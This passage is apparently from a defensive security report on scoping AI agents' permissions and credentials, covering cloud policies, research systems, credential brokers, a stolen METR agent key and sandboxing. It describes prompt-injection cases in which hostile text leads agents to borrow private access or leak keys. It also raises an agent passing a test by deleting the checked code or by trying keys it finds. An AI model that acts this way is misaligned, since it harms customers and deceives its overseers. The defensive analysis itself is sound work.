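One remedy is a token that each holder can restrict further before passing it on. An agent could add the conditions "only the documentation" and "only for ten minutes" to its token and give the restricted token to a sub-agent, which can't remove them. Such tokens, called macaroons, are older than today's agents. They work only if the service that receives them can interpret the conditions, and there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing an agent's task.

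An agent with its own identity also needs an owner and an entry in a register that lists its tools. Otherwise its reach can grow without anyone changing its code. In Surapani and colleagues' example, an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email. They recommend requiring a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, and keeping the entry after the agent is retired so that investigators can still trace what it did. They also caution that a burdensome process leads people to run agents without registering them.

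### How cloud limits combine

Cloud providers let administrators limit the same identity in several places. In AWS, a role has a policy that lists what it may do. An administrator can also give the role a permissions boundary, which is an upper limit on what that policy can grant. A program that requests temporary credentials for the role can attach a session policy, which narrows that set of credentials further. If R, B and S are the actions that the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy allow, the agent can take only the actions that appear in all three:

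E = R ∩ B ∩ S

Suppose the billing test needs a file from cloud storage, and the agent uses a role the team also uses for other work. The session policy allows reading from any storage because its author didn't want to list every folder.

| Action | Role's policy | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Allows | Allows | Allows | The agent can do it |
| Change the test file | Allows | Allows | Omits | AWS refuses |
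| Read customer records | Omits | Allows | Allows | AWS refuses |
| Create a new role | Allows | Omits | Omits | AWS refuses |

If a session policy is too broad but the agent's role has no permission to read customer records, the agent still can't read them, because a session policy or permissions boundary never grants access by itself. Each limit can therefore reduce the damage from a mistake in another, which is useful when different people maintain them. For example, the deployment role that UNC6426 used could create an administrator. A permissions boundary that excluded that permission would have blocked this step, even with the role's own policy unchanged.

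A session policy suits a limit that changes with each task, because the role itself can stay the same. But the policy restricts only the credentials issued with it. If the agent can also get the role's ordinary credentials from the metadata service, it can avoid the limit. The program that requests the narrowed credentials should therefore run outside the agent's environment, and the agent's machine should have a different role.

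The formula also leaves out policies attached to the resource. A storage folder's policy can sometimes grant access directly to a named session, even if the boundary and session policy don't include it. A reviewer has to read those policies too, or add explicit denials, which override any permission.

Even carefully chosen cloud permissions limit an agent's actions without regard to their purpose. They can let an agent read a folder, but they can't restrict that reading to a particular task, such as a billing repair. They also usually can't distinguish a harmless sequence of calls from a dangerous one. Researchers have built several systems to address these problems.

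### Systems that follow the task

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework that arranges resources in hierarchies. Permission to read a calendar for 2026 covers October 2026, and permission for October covers each day in it. When an agent makes a call, the application reports which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts those the agent has and allows the call only if none remain. If an agent with permission for January requests events up to 15 February, AC4A refuses the call, and the user can see that permission for February was missing.

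AC4A can also hide parts of a web page from an agent that works through a browser. Anything on the page that no rule covers stays visible, so leaving out a rule exposes information. For APIs, AC4A can instead require broad permission for any unlisted call, which is safer.

PAuth, a system from Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, limits the exact arguments. An ordinary OAuth permission might let an agent make transfers, when the user wanted only one transfer of $100 to Bob. Finer permissions don't fully solve this, because the right amount may depend on information the agent has yet to fetch. The paper's example is a request to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance from a Chase account. PAuth handles it as follows:

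1. The user approves the task, and each bank receives its text.
2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program, from which it works out what call to expect.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a signature that the agent can't forge.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 to Citi. Chase checks the signature and the calculation, then makes the payment.

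If the agent asked for $101 or named another recipient, Chase would refuse and ask the user. This final check compares the call with fixed rules and doesn't involve the language model. Companies would have to change their services to support this check, or run a trusted intermediary.

Other systems work at the level of visible tools. AgenTRIM checks what each tool really does before the agent starts, then filters the available tools at every step, according to Surapani and colleagues. Iyer and Babu's system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), has a description of what each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. It looks for a route to the goal with the lowest total of

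number of tools + λ × total risk

where a read-only tool has a risk of 0, a reversible change has 1 and an irreversible or outwardly visible action has 4. The owner chooses λ to say how strongly to avoid risk. RACG shows the agent only the next tools on that route, and shows a risky tool only after a trusted step has recorded that the action is authorised. Setting λ too low caused an odd failure. The system chose short routes through dangerous tools and then refused to show those tools, so half the tasks that required authorisation failed. With λ at 2, all of them succeeded.

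SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, which subjects every program to central rules it can't override. The system labels each agent, tool and data source, then tracks how information passes between them. A rule can block any path from an unfiltered web page to a tool that changes something, even if the path runs through another agent. This catches unsafe combinations of calls that each look harmless.

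### What the tests measured

AC4A's evidence consists of two case studies, a game of noughts and crosses and a flight booking, so it gives no attack or completion rate to compare. Surapani and colleagues note that AgenTRIM was evaluated on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with hidden attacks, but don't report its scores. The other three systems have figures:

| System | Test | Attacks | Ordinary work | Overhead |
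|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for ordinary work | 39% succeeded without it, none with it | 73% correct without it, 68% with it | About a third more tokens; 3 to 6 seconds per task instead of about 2 |
| RACG | RiskGate, with simulated tools and seven models | 25% led to a high-risk call under a simpler filter, none under RACG | All tasks needing authorisation completed under both | About 17% more tokens than the simpler filter |
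| PAuth | AuthBench, with 100 tasks and 634 calls outside them | Blocked all 634 | 100 fully specified tasks ran without asking the user, as did 71 in their original wording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each service |

SEAgent and PAuth both scored perfectly against attacks, but their tests measured different things, so the scores don't show that the systems are equally good. Most of the tasks for both came from AgentDojo. The attacks in SEAgent's tests tried to mislead a model, which sometimes resisted without help. PAuth's testers sent altered calls directly, so their score measures whether the check recognises a wrong call, not how often an agent would make one. The name AuthBench is also ambiguous, since *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes another AuthBench, in which models write sets of permissions.

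RACG's result follows almost entirely from its design. Under the simpler filter, all seven models made high-risk calls in exactly 25 per cent of trials, the share of tasks in which that filter exposed the dangerous tool too early. The researchers forced the models to choose a tool wherever the interface supported this, which probably explains why such different models behaved identically. The test confirms that an agent can't call a tool the system withholds, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would misuse a tool they can see.

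RiskGate also treats some facts as authorisation too readily. For example, it counts reading a file as approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu require such facts to come from verified metadata or an explicit user action, but only the user action is approval. They acknowledge that the protection fails if an attacker can forge these facts.

With SEAgent, the share of correct calls on ordinary tasks with two tools fell from 74 to 50 per cent, a larger drop than the average across tasks. Without SEAgent's memory component, the share fell from 79 to 71 per cent on two-tool tasks and rose slightly on tasks with one tool or with three or more. Ji and colleagues see no noticeable loss of usability, which is too generous for two-tool tasks. They also report that SEAgent used fewer tokens when several agents worked together, but they ran that test without enforcing the security rules.

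None of these tests focuses on an agent that writes and runs code. Ji and colleagues left out a software-development scenario because its arrangement of agents was too complex. The published scores are therefore a weak guide to the case of the failing test, where one permitted command can run almost anything.

### Who writes the limits

One objection to such detailed rules is that they take too long to write, and few developers seem to write them. Of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine described controlling which data and tools their agents could access, and eight described restricting the tools or how agents used them. Some of the others may have had limits that they didn't mention.

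Much of the work doesn't need to be repeated for each task. The maker of a calendar can describe its resources once for every agent that uses it, and a company can reuse one set of labels for its tools. Ji and colleagues used only four general rules in their tests. A language model proposed the labels, and people corrected them. When Iyer and Babu's two reviewers disagreed about how risky a tool was, they used the higher rating, which is sensible because a rating that is too high usually only adds an extra check.

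AC4A relies on correct descriptions of the data each call needs. If a calendar reports that a call needs only January's events but the call also returns events from February, AC4A will allow it because it has no independent way to check.

Permissions that change with every task are harder to write, though a language model could write them. If the agent's working material includes a stranger's text, instructions in that text may influence the permissions the model writes as well as the agent's actions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an owner can clear the working material before deriving new permissions, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. A system called Progent uses a less drastic rule that lets permissions shrink automatically but requires approval before they grow.

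PAuth derives its limits from the user's request, which the agent can't alter once the user approves it. This works well when the request is complete, but 29 of the 100 original tasks left out details or referred to another source, such as a message with a new colleague's address, so PAuth stopped to ask the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up such details first and submit a fuller task for approval.

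That suggestion brings the danger back. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and an attacker has changed the account number on it, the agent may copy the wrong number into the fuller task. Every bank will then enforce the task with the attacker's account number. PAuth assumes that the user reviews each task carefully, so its security here depends on the user noticing the wrong number.

### Approval and refusals

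Asking a person to approve each sensitive action is less safe than it seems, because people soon stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. This figure doesn't prove that the users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. To tell whether they were, we'd need to know how many of the bad requests the users refused.

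Requiring approval for every tool call would burden users with many requests. In PAuth's test set, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Users would also have to check intermediate amounts and addresses that they never specified. It is better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and deployments.

A useful permission request also specifies the action, its target and the data involved, and offers a narrower alternative. In the billing repair, it might show that the agent is asking to install a new package after reading a comment from someone outside the company. Parkinson and colleagues add that the system that issues permissions should provide this explanation, because a hostile instruction could influence the agent's own account.

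In AC4A, the user can choose what an agent does after it is refused access. The agent can ask for permission, look for a way to do without it, or draft a permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, a language model grants whatever permissions the agent lacks. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure and recommend it only for experiments or where keeping a log is enough.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to reduce both refusals and requests for approval, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to an outer limit that its owner sets. It pays from a budget that refills over time, so small additions don't need a person's approval but a long series of them uses up the budget. Borrowed permissions cost the following amount per minute:

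s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Each h starts at 1 and is higher when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s rises as the agent gets closer to combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system always refuses the third.

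In one example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Because it has already read public issues, which count as untrusted text, reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a way to send data out, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first and holds write permission for only six minutes uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for its second request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

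The budget limits how much access an agent can accumulate, even if the agent ignores how many units each permission uses. With 600 units at the start and 5 more each minute, it can spend at most 900 in an hour. Write permission uses at least 3 units a minute, so 900 units are enough for write access to no more than five repositories for the whole hour. But an agent can copy a private file in seconds, so permissions whose misuse can't be undone need to be banned outright or approved for each use.

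The budget also makes a large request easier to notice. In a second example, a hostile instruction in a public issue leads the agent to borrow read access to private repositories one after another. After eight, the budget allows no more, and the system combines the agent's next 22 requests into one question for the owner. An owner who had asked only for a summary of some issues would have good reason to refuse. The agent could never publish what it had read, even after returning the read permission, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

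These figures come from a short simulation with values chosen for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues haven't shown that a model would choose the cheaper route, or that owners could set prices without blocking ordinary work. Their guarantees also assume that every credential the agent can use passes through the system, but an agent could use a key forgotten in a project file without being charged.

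### When a permitted action does harm

An agent can also do damage without exceeding any of these limits. To fix the billing test, it must be able to edit the billing code. It could make the test pass by deleting the calculation it checks, or introduce a rounding error that overcharges customers. Both changes require the same permission as a correct repair. Iyer and Babu exclude this kind of harm from RACG's guarantee, along with wrong arguments to an authorised tool.

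Narrow permissions help because they limit what somebody has to check. If the agent can only propose changes to one repository, a reviewer can read each proposal before anyone runs the code in production. If the agent could deploy its own changes, an error might reach customers before the reviewer knew about it. The company can also keep a second set of tests that the agent can't edit.

Reading can be harmful in the same way. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that is allowed to read its user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and combines them to infer a relationship that no single source reveals. The user approved access to every source, and the assistant may need all of them for its work. The researchers list possible responses, such as tracking where information came from or requiring approval before an agent shares sensitive conclusions, but consider the problem unsolved.

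## Keeping credentials away from the agent

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with a credential, but an agent that can read the credential can still copy it into a transcript or post it for a stranger. The agent can use the service without reading the credential if another program holds it, calls the service and returns the results.

### One call through a credential broker

A credential broker is a separate service that makes authenticated calls for an agent. Suppose the agent has repaired the billing test and wants to propose its change on GitHub:

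1. The agent asks the broker to open a pull request in the billing repository. The request names the service and the action but contains no GitHub token.
2. The broker works out which agent is calling and for which task, for example from a minor credential that only the broker accepts.
3. The broker checks the repository, the type of action and the number of recent calls against rules that an administrator has set.
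4. It adds the GitHub token and sends the request to GitHub's address, which the administrator has also fixed in advance.
5. It removes anything from GitHub's reply that the agent doesn't need, records the call and returns the rest.

The agent can still leak the minor credential, but the credential is useless to anyone who can't contact the broker. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes the change as giving a model a narrow action it can't export instead of a key. The paper's prototype also runs commands on remote machines for the agent, so the agent never holds the login keys for those machines.

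*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare companies in which the broker is a small proxy that runs next to each agent. The proxy holds the keys for the language model, the code host, the issue tracker and Google's cloud, and it limits the rate, size and destination of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but can't get the keys. An audit of the agents had found keys in shell settings and files that any user of the machine could read.

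Encryption makes brokers harder to set up. A proxy can't add a key to an encrypted request without first decrypting the request. Anthropic explains that the administrator then has to install a certificate on the agent's machine so that programs there trust the proxy, and that some programs ignore the settings that direct traffic to it. A custom tool avoids the decryption because the program behind it calls the service from outside the agent's machine, but somebody has to provide a tool for each service.

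### A test of one broker

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, on 27 September 2026, of a credential broker called Corvic Security Vault. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. The vault keeps each credential in a connector, a record that ties the credential to one service's address. Code that an agent runs gets only the connector's name. When the code calls that address, the platform adds the credential where the code can't see it.

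The researchers ran two experiments in the platform's sandbox, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. They made 16 checks and wrote down the secure outcome of each beforehand. One check was that an authenticated call to GitHub succeeded. Without it, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed the leak tests too.

All 16 checks came out as expected. The code called GitHub successfully without containing a credential. It found none in its 20 environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store keys, or in its own copy of the request. The platform also didn't send the credential to three sites that return whatever they receive, or to two unrelated services. Two cloud metadata services didn't respond.

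The FRED connector leaked nothing, but it failed because it put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the request URL. The researchers scored this failure separately from security. It could still become a security problem, because a developer whose connector fails may be tempted to paste the key into the chat.

This is reasonable evidence that the vault kept keys separate from code in the cases tested. But the researchers chose a few checks for their employer's product and ran them in their own account. They didn't test redirected requests, or what happens if an attacker controls a service that is supposed to receive the credential. They searched for known credential formats, so they could have missed an unfamiliar one. They also didn't check how the vault stores its keys or separates its customers.

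The experiments also did not include an attack on an agent. They show that code couldn't find the key, but not how much harm a misled agent could do by using the connector. Kenney and colleagues think the most valuable next step is a test with hostile instructions.

### What a broker leaves open

A broker prevents an agent from copying a key, so nobody can use the key elsewhere or after the task ends. But the agent can still be led to misuse the access the broker allows. If the broker's rules let it open pull requests in a public repository, text written by a stranger could lead it to include private code in a pull request. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same gap in OAuth, which checks the token but can't stop a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority.

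Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding a vault. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the small drop for connectors follows from how a vault works, because a token that can delete repositories can still delete them when a broker sends it.

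An agent may also bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a gateway that checks agents' calls, ranks three remedies from weakest to strongest:

- A program checks the agent's settings and raises an error if they include built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
- The agent runs on a network whose only way out is the gateway, without access to the host machine's files.
- The gateway holds all the secrets, so a tool that bypasses it has no key to use.

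A broker that holds all the secrets is a valuable target. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the access broker's single credential had administrator rights on many clusters. A safer broker would hold a separate, narrow credential for each service and run on a machine where no agent can execute code.

### METR's stolen key

An agent that can read its key may reveal it to somebody. METR (2026) describes a theft in March 2026 that began when one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a Google login. The researcher had built the application with AI-generated code, and a fault in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days.

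An attacker found a METR agent online, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, and got it to reveal the key for its language model. The attacker also added their own login key to the agent's machine. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

The broken login in effect made the attacker the agent's user, so they could instruct it directly instead of hiding an instruction in a document. A filter on outside documents wouldn't have caught the request.

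METR missed the theft partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many odd errors. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. The loss averaged about $29,000 a day. A cap of $1,000 a day would have limited the total loss to $21,000, even if nobody had noticed the theft.

A broker could have enforced that cap, since every request would have gone through it. The attacker could still have used the models from the compromised machine, but would have had no key to steal. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information.

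A spending cap needs to work automatically. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes three developers in Mexico who reported that their bill, normally about $180 a month, rose to $82,000 in two days in February 2026. If an alert had reached them the next morning, much of the money might already have been gone.

### Isolated machines and egress control

A broker does little good if other keys are stored on the agent's machine. Running the agent on an isolated machine that contains only the project avoids this. Containers are the lightest common form of isolation, but they share an operating system, and a flaw in it may let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is more strongly isolated, though this still depends on the software that runs the virtual machine.

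Isolation has to cover both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change files outside its sandbox may be able to remove the network restriction. Claude Code's sandbox limits both, and the limits also apply to every program that a command starts.

Egress control limits which outside addresses a machine or program may contact, usually with an approved list. A misled agent can still send data to any address on the list. Cursor, for example, uploads agents' screenshots to one storage folder at Amazon. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns customers not to approve all of Amazon's storage addresses in the same region as that folder, because an attacker could have a folder there too.

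Some traffic bypasses the list. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent covers only programs the agent starts through its shell tool. According to GitHub, it doesn't cover tool servers or setup steps, and a sophisticated attack may get past it. In a Claude Code cloud session with network access switched off, the agent can still contact Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic acknowledges that data could leave that way.

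The hardest gap to see is an approved service with wider access than the agent. OpenAI's package service, for example, could contact the internet when the test containers couldn't. Before approving an address, the owner has to find out what the service there can contact and who else can write to it.

The owner can have a separate program download approved packages and copy them to a store with no outside connection. Agents could only read from the store, and each workload would have its own so that agents couldn't leave one another messages. Developers would have to wait for any package that isn't already there.

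### Where coding products keep credentials

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that developers handle agents' secrets ad hoc, without standard methods. The table compares four products that run coding agents in the cloud. It draws on documentation from Anthropic and Cursor, on OpenAI's *Cloud environments* and on GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*.

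| Product | Credentials kept from the agent's commands | Credentials its commands can read | Network access by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (hosted by Anthropic) | The GitHub token and "network secrets", which a proxy adds after a request leaves the machine | Any in environment variables | Package registries and other approved addresses |
| Codex | Setup secrets, which Codex removes before the agent starts | Any in environment variables | None |
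| Copilot cloud agent | The repository's pipeline secrets | Most secrets set up for the agent | GitHub, package registries and other approved addresses |
| Cursor cloud agents | Build secrets, which only the build of the machine's image receives | Runtime secrets | Any address |

Claude Code's network secrets are the closest of these to a credential broker, because the agent can use a key throughout its task without being able to read it. But the proxy adds the key to any request for an approved host, whatever the request does. Adding a secret for a host also lets the agent contact that host, even if the network settings would otherwise block it. Companies that run sessions on their own machines don't get network secrets and have to arrange their own protection.

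Anthropic's protections have changed quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* told users not to add keys, because there was no store for secrets. The GitHub proxy then accepted changes only to the session's working branch. It no longer limits which branches an agent can change, and Anthropic tells customers to set that limit at GitHub. The agent now needs to read fewer keys, but a repository owner who hasn't protected the main branch has lost a safeguard.

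Codex's method works for a password needed only to install private packages. It doesn't help if a test needs a database password while the agent is working. The owner also has to check what the setup script leaves behind, since a key it writes to a file will still be there when the agent starts.

Copilot masks secrets in its session logs, and Cursor replaces runtime secrets in transcripts and commits with a placeholder. Cursor's *Security overview* states that the secret values never reach the model. Masking reduces accidental leaks, but any command the agent runs can still use a secret and may be able to send it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that putting a stored secret into an agent's environment exposes it to code the agent writes, and recommends using a broker instead.

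A developer can get similar protection on their own computer. *Manage credentials*, a guide from the container software company Docker, describes how to run an agent in a sandbox that contains only a placeholder for the key, while a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real one. Docker also forwards signature requests to the developer's SSH keys. Docker's *Credentials* explains that programs in the sandbox can get a signature but can't read or copy the private key. A misled agent could still use the key while the connection is open.

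All these descriptions of how the products should behave come from the vendors. Guan's tests in April showed that Copilot could leak credentials despite several layers of protection, so relying on documentation alone would be unwise.

### What a short expiry time buys

In the case Microsoft reported, an attacker's agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching for a key. How much safer a one-hour token is than a one-year token depends mostly on how soon an attacker starts.

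Suppose a token lasts for a time L and leaks at a random moment in its life. An attacker starts after a delay d and needs a further time t. The chance that they finish before the token expires is

1 − (d + t)/L

or zero if d + t is longer than L. For an intrusion that takes five minutes, this gives:

| When the attacker starts | One-hour token | One-year token |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 92% | Over 99.99% |
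| An hour after the leak | 0 | About 99.99% |
| A day after the leak | 0 | 99.7% |

Short expiry gives almost complete protection against somebody who finds an old token in a log, a backup or a past commit, but it does very little against an agent that acts immediately. The token would have to expire in ten minutes to halve that agent's chance of finishing.

Other attacks may take longer. Help Net Security reports, citing an FBI alert, that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If an intrusion takes two hours, a one-hour token will expire partway through, but by then the attacker may have found another credential.

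Many agents need to work for longer than an hour, so they must be able to renew their tokens, and anyone who controls the agent can renew them too. For example, Cursor's cloud agents can request short-lived tokens for a customer's cloud roles from inside their machines. This is still better than storing a permanent key there.

Tying a key to hardware protects it from being copied throughout the key's life. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes doing this for agents and requiring a person to approve individual actions. The approval is needed because the hardware can't detect whether a stranger's text prompted the agent's request.

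### Rotation, revocation and decoys

Rotation means regularly replacing a credential and cancelling the old one. If the owner replaces a one-year key every 30 days, a stolen copy works for 30 days at most. Any program that still has the old key will also stop working, so the owner needs a list of the programs that use each key, which many companies don't have. A broker makes rotation easier because only the broker's copy has to change.

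Revoking a stolen key may not be enough to remove an intruder. At METR, cancelling the model key alone would have left the attacker's own login key on the machine. METR also shut down the machine and replaced every credential on it. Help Net Security advises owners to look for keys, accounts and roles that an intruder may have created with the stolen key.

Revoking a token doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. They keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to give tokens short lifetimes.

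Revocation has to be automatic to stop a five-minute intrusion, so false alarms will sometimes cancel a key that somebody needs. A false alarm interrupts only the agent if it has its own credential. But if the agent shares a key with the company's website, revoking that key also takes down the website, so the owner will understandably hesitate to automate revocation.

A decoy credential can provide a reliable alarm. It looks like a real key but gives access to nothing, and no program has a legitimate reason to use it. Any attempt to use it shows that a person or agent is trying keys they have found.

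If an agent tries keys in random order and can't tell which are decoys, the probability that it uses a decoy before any working key is *m*/(*m* + *k*), where *m* is the number of decoys and *k* the number of working keys. With 12 decoys and 4 working keys, that is 75 per cent. Keys that no longer work don't affect the result. If using a decoy only triggers an email, the agent has time to try the remaining keys, so the alarm should also cut off the agent's access.

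Decoy credentials don't detect an agent that reads keys without using them. In GitGuardian's test, the model declined to use the credentials it found, so decoys would have raised no alarm. Decoys also don't detect misuse of a key the agent already has. An alarm may come from a well-meaning agent trying to get a test to pass, though its owner would want to know about that too.

### Redesigning the deployment

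In the earlier worked example, an agent's token covered 12 repositories. Through one repository's pipeline, the agent could reach 55 resources, including 3 databases and 40 stored secrets. Suppose its task is to fix a test in that repository, which is the worst case, and that the service the pipeline deploys uses one of the databases. The company adds these controls in order:

| Control | Agent's reach | Cost in convenience |
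|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | None |
| A broker holds the GitHub token | 55 | Somebody has to set up the broker, and some tools won't work with it |
| The agent runs on an isolated machine that can contact only the broker and a package store | 55 | The developer's usual tools are missing, and new packages take longer to get |
| The broker allows access only to the task's repository | 44 | A repair that affects two repositories needs a second permission |
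| The deployment role can update only one service | 3 | An administrator has to create any new role |
| The role accepts only jobs that a person has approved | 1 | Each deployment waits for the approver |
| The agent's access ends with the task | 1, then 0 | A follow-up request needs new permission |

Reach includes whatever the agent can do through another program, so the broker and the isolated machine don't reduce the total of 55, but they are still worth having. Without the broker, someone who stole the token could use it from anywhere until it expired or the company revoked it. Without the isolated machine, the total would probably be higher, because the agent could also use every other key on the developer's computer and any role available from the metadata service.

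Limiting the agent to one repository helps much less than it seems to, because the agent can still reach the databases and secrets from this one. If the task were in any of the other 11 repositories, the same limit would cut the agent's reach from 55 to 1.

Either change to the deployment role would achieve most of the reduction alone. Requiring approval would cut the original 55 to 12, and limiting the role to one service would cut it to 14. A company that can make only one of these changes should limit the role, despite the slightly higher number, because an approver might miss a malicious change. The limited role would then expose one service and one database, whereas the original role would expose everything.

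The broker remains a weak point because its stored token covers all 12 repositories. Anyone who takes over the broker can reach them all, even though the agent can reach only one.

Developers will probably find the wait for approval the most annoying drawback, especially if they deploy several times a day. The company could let the pipeline deploy to a test copy of the service without approval. This would raise the agent's reach from 1 to 2, if the test copy has its own credentials and can't connect to the live database.
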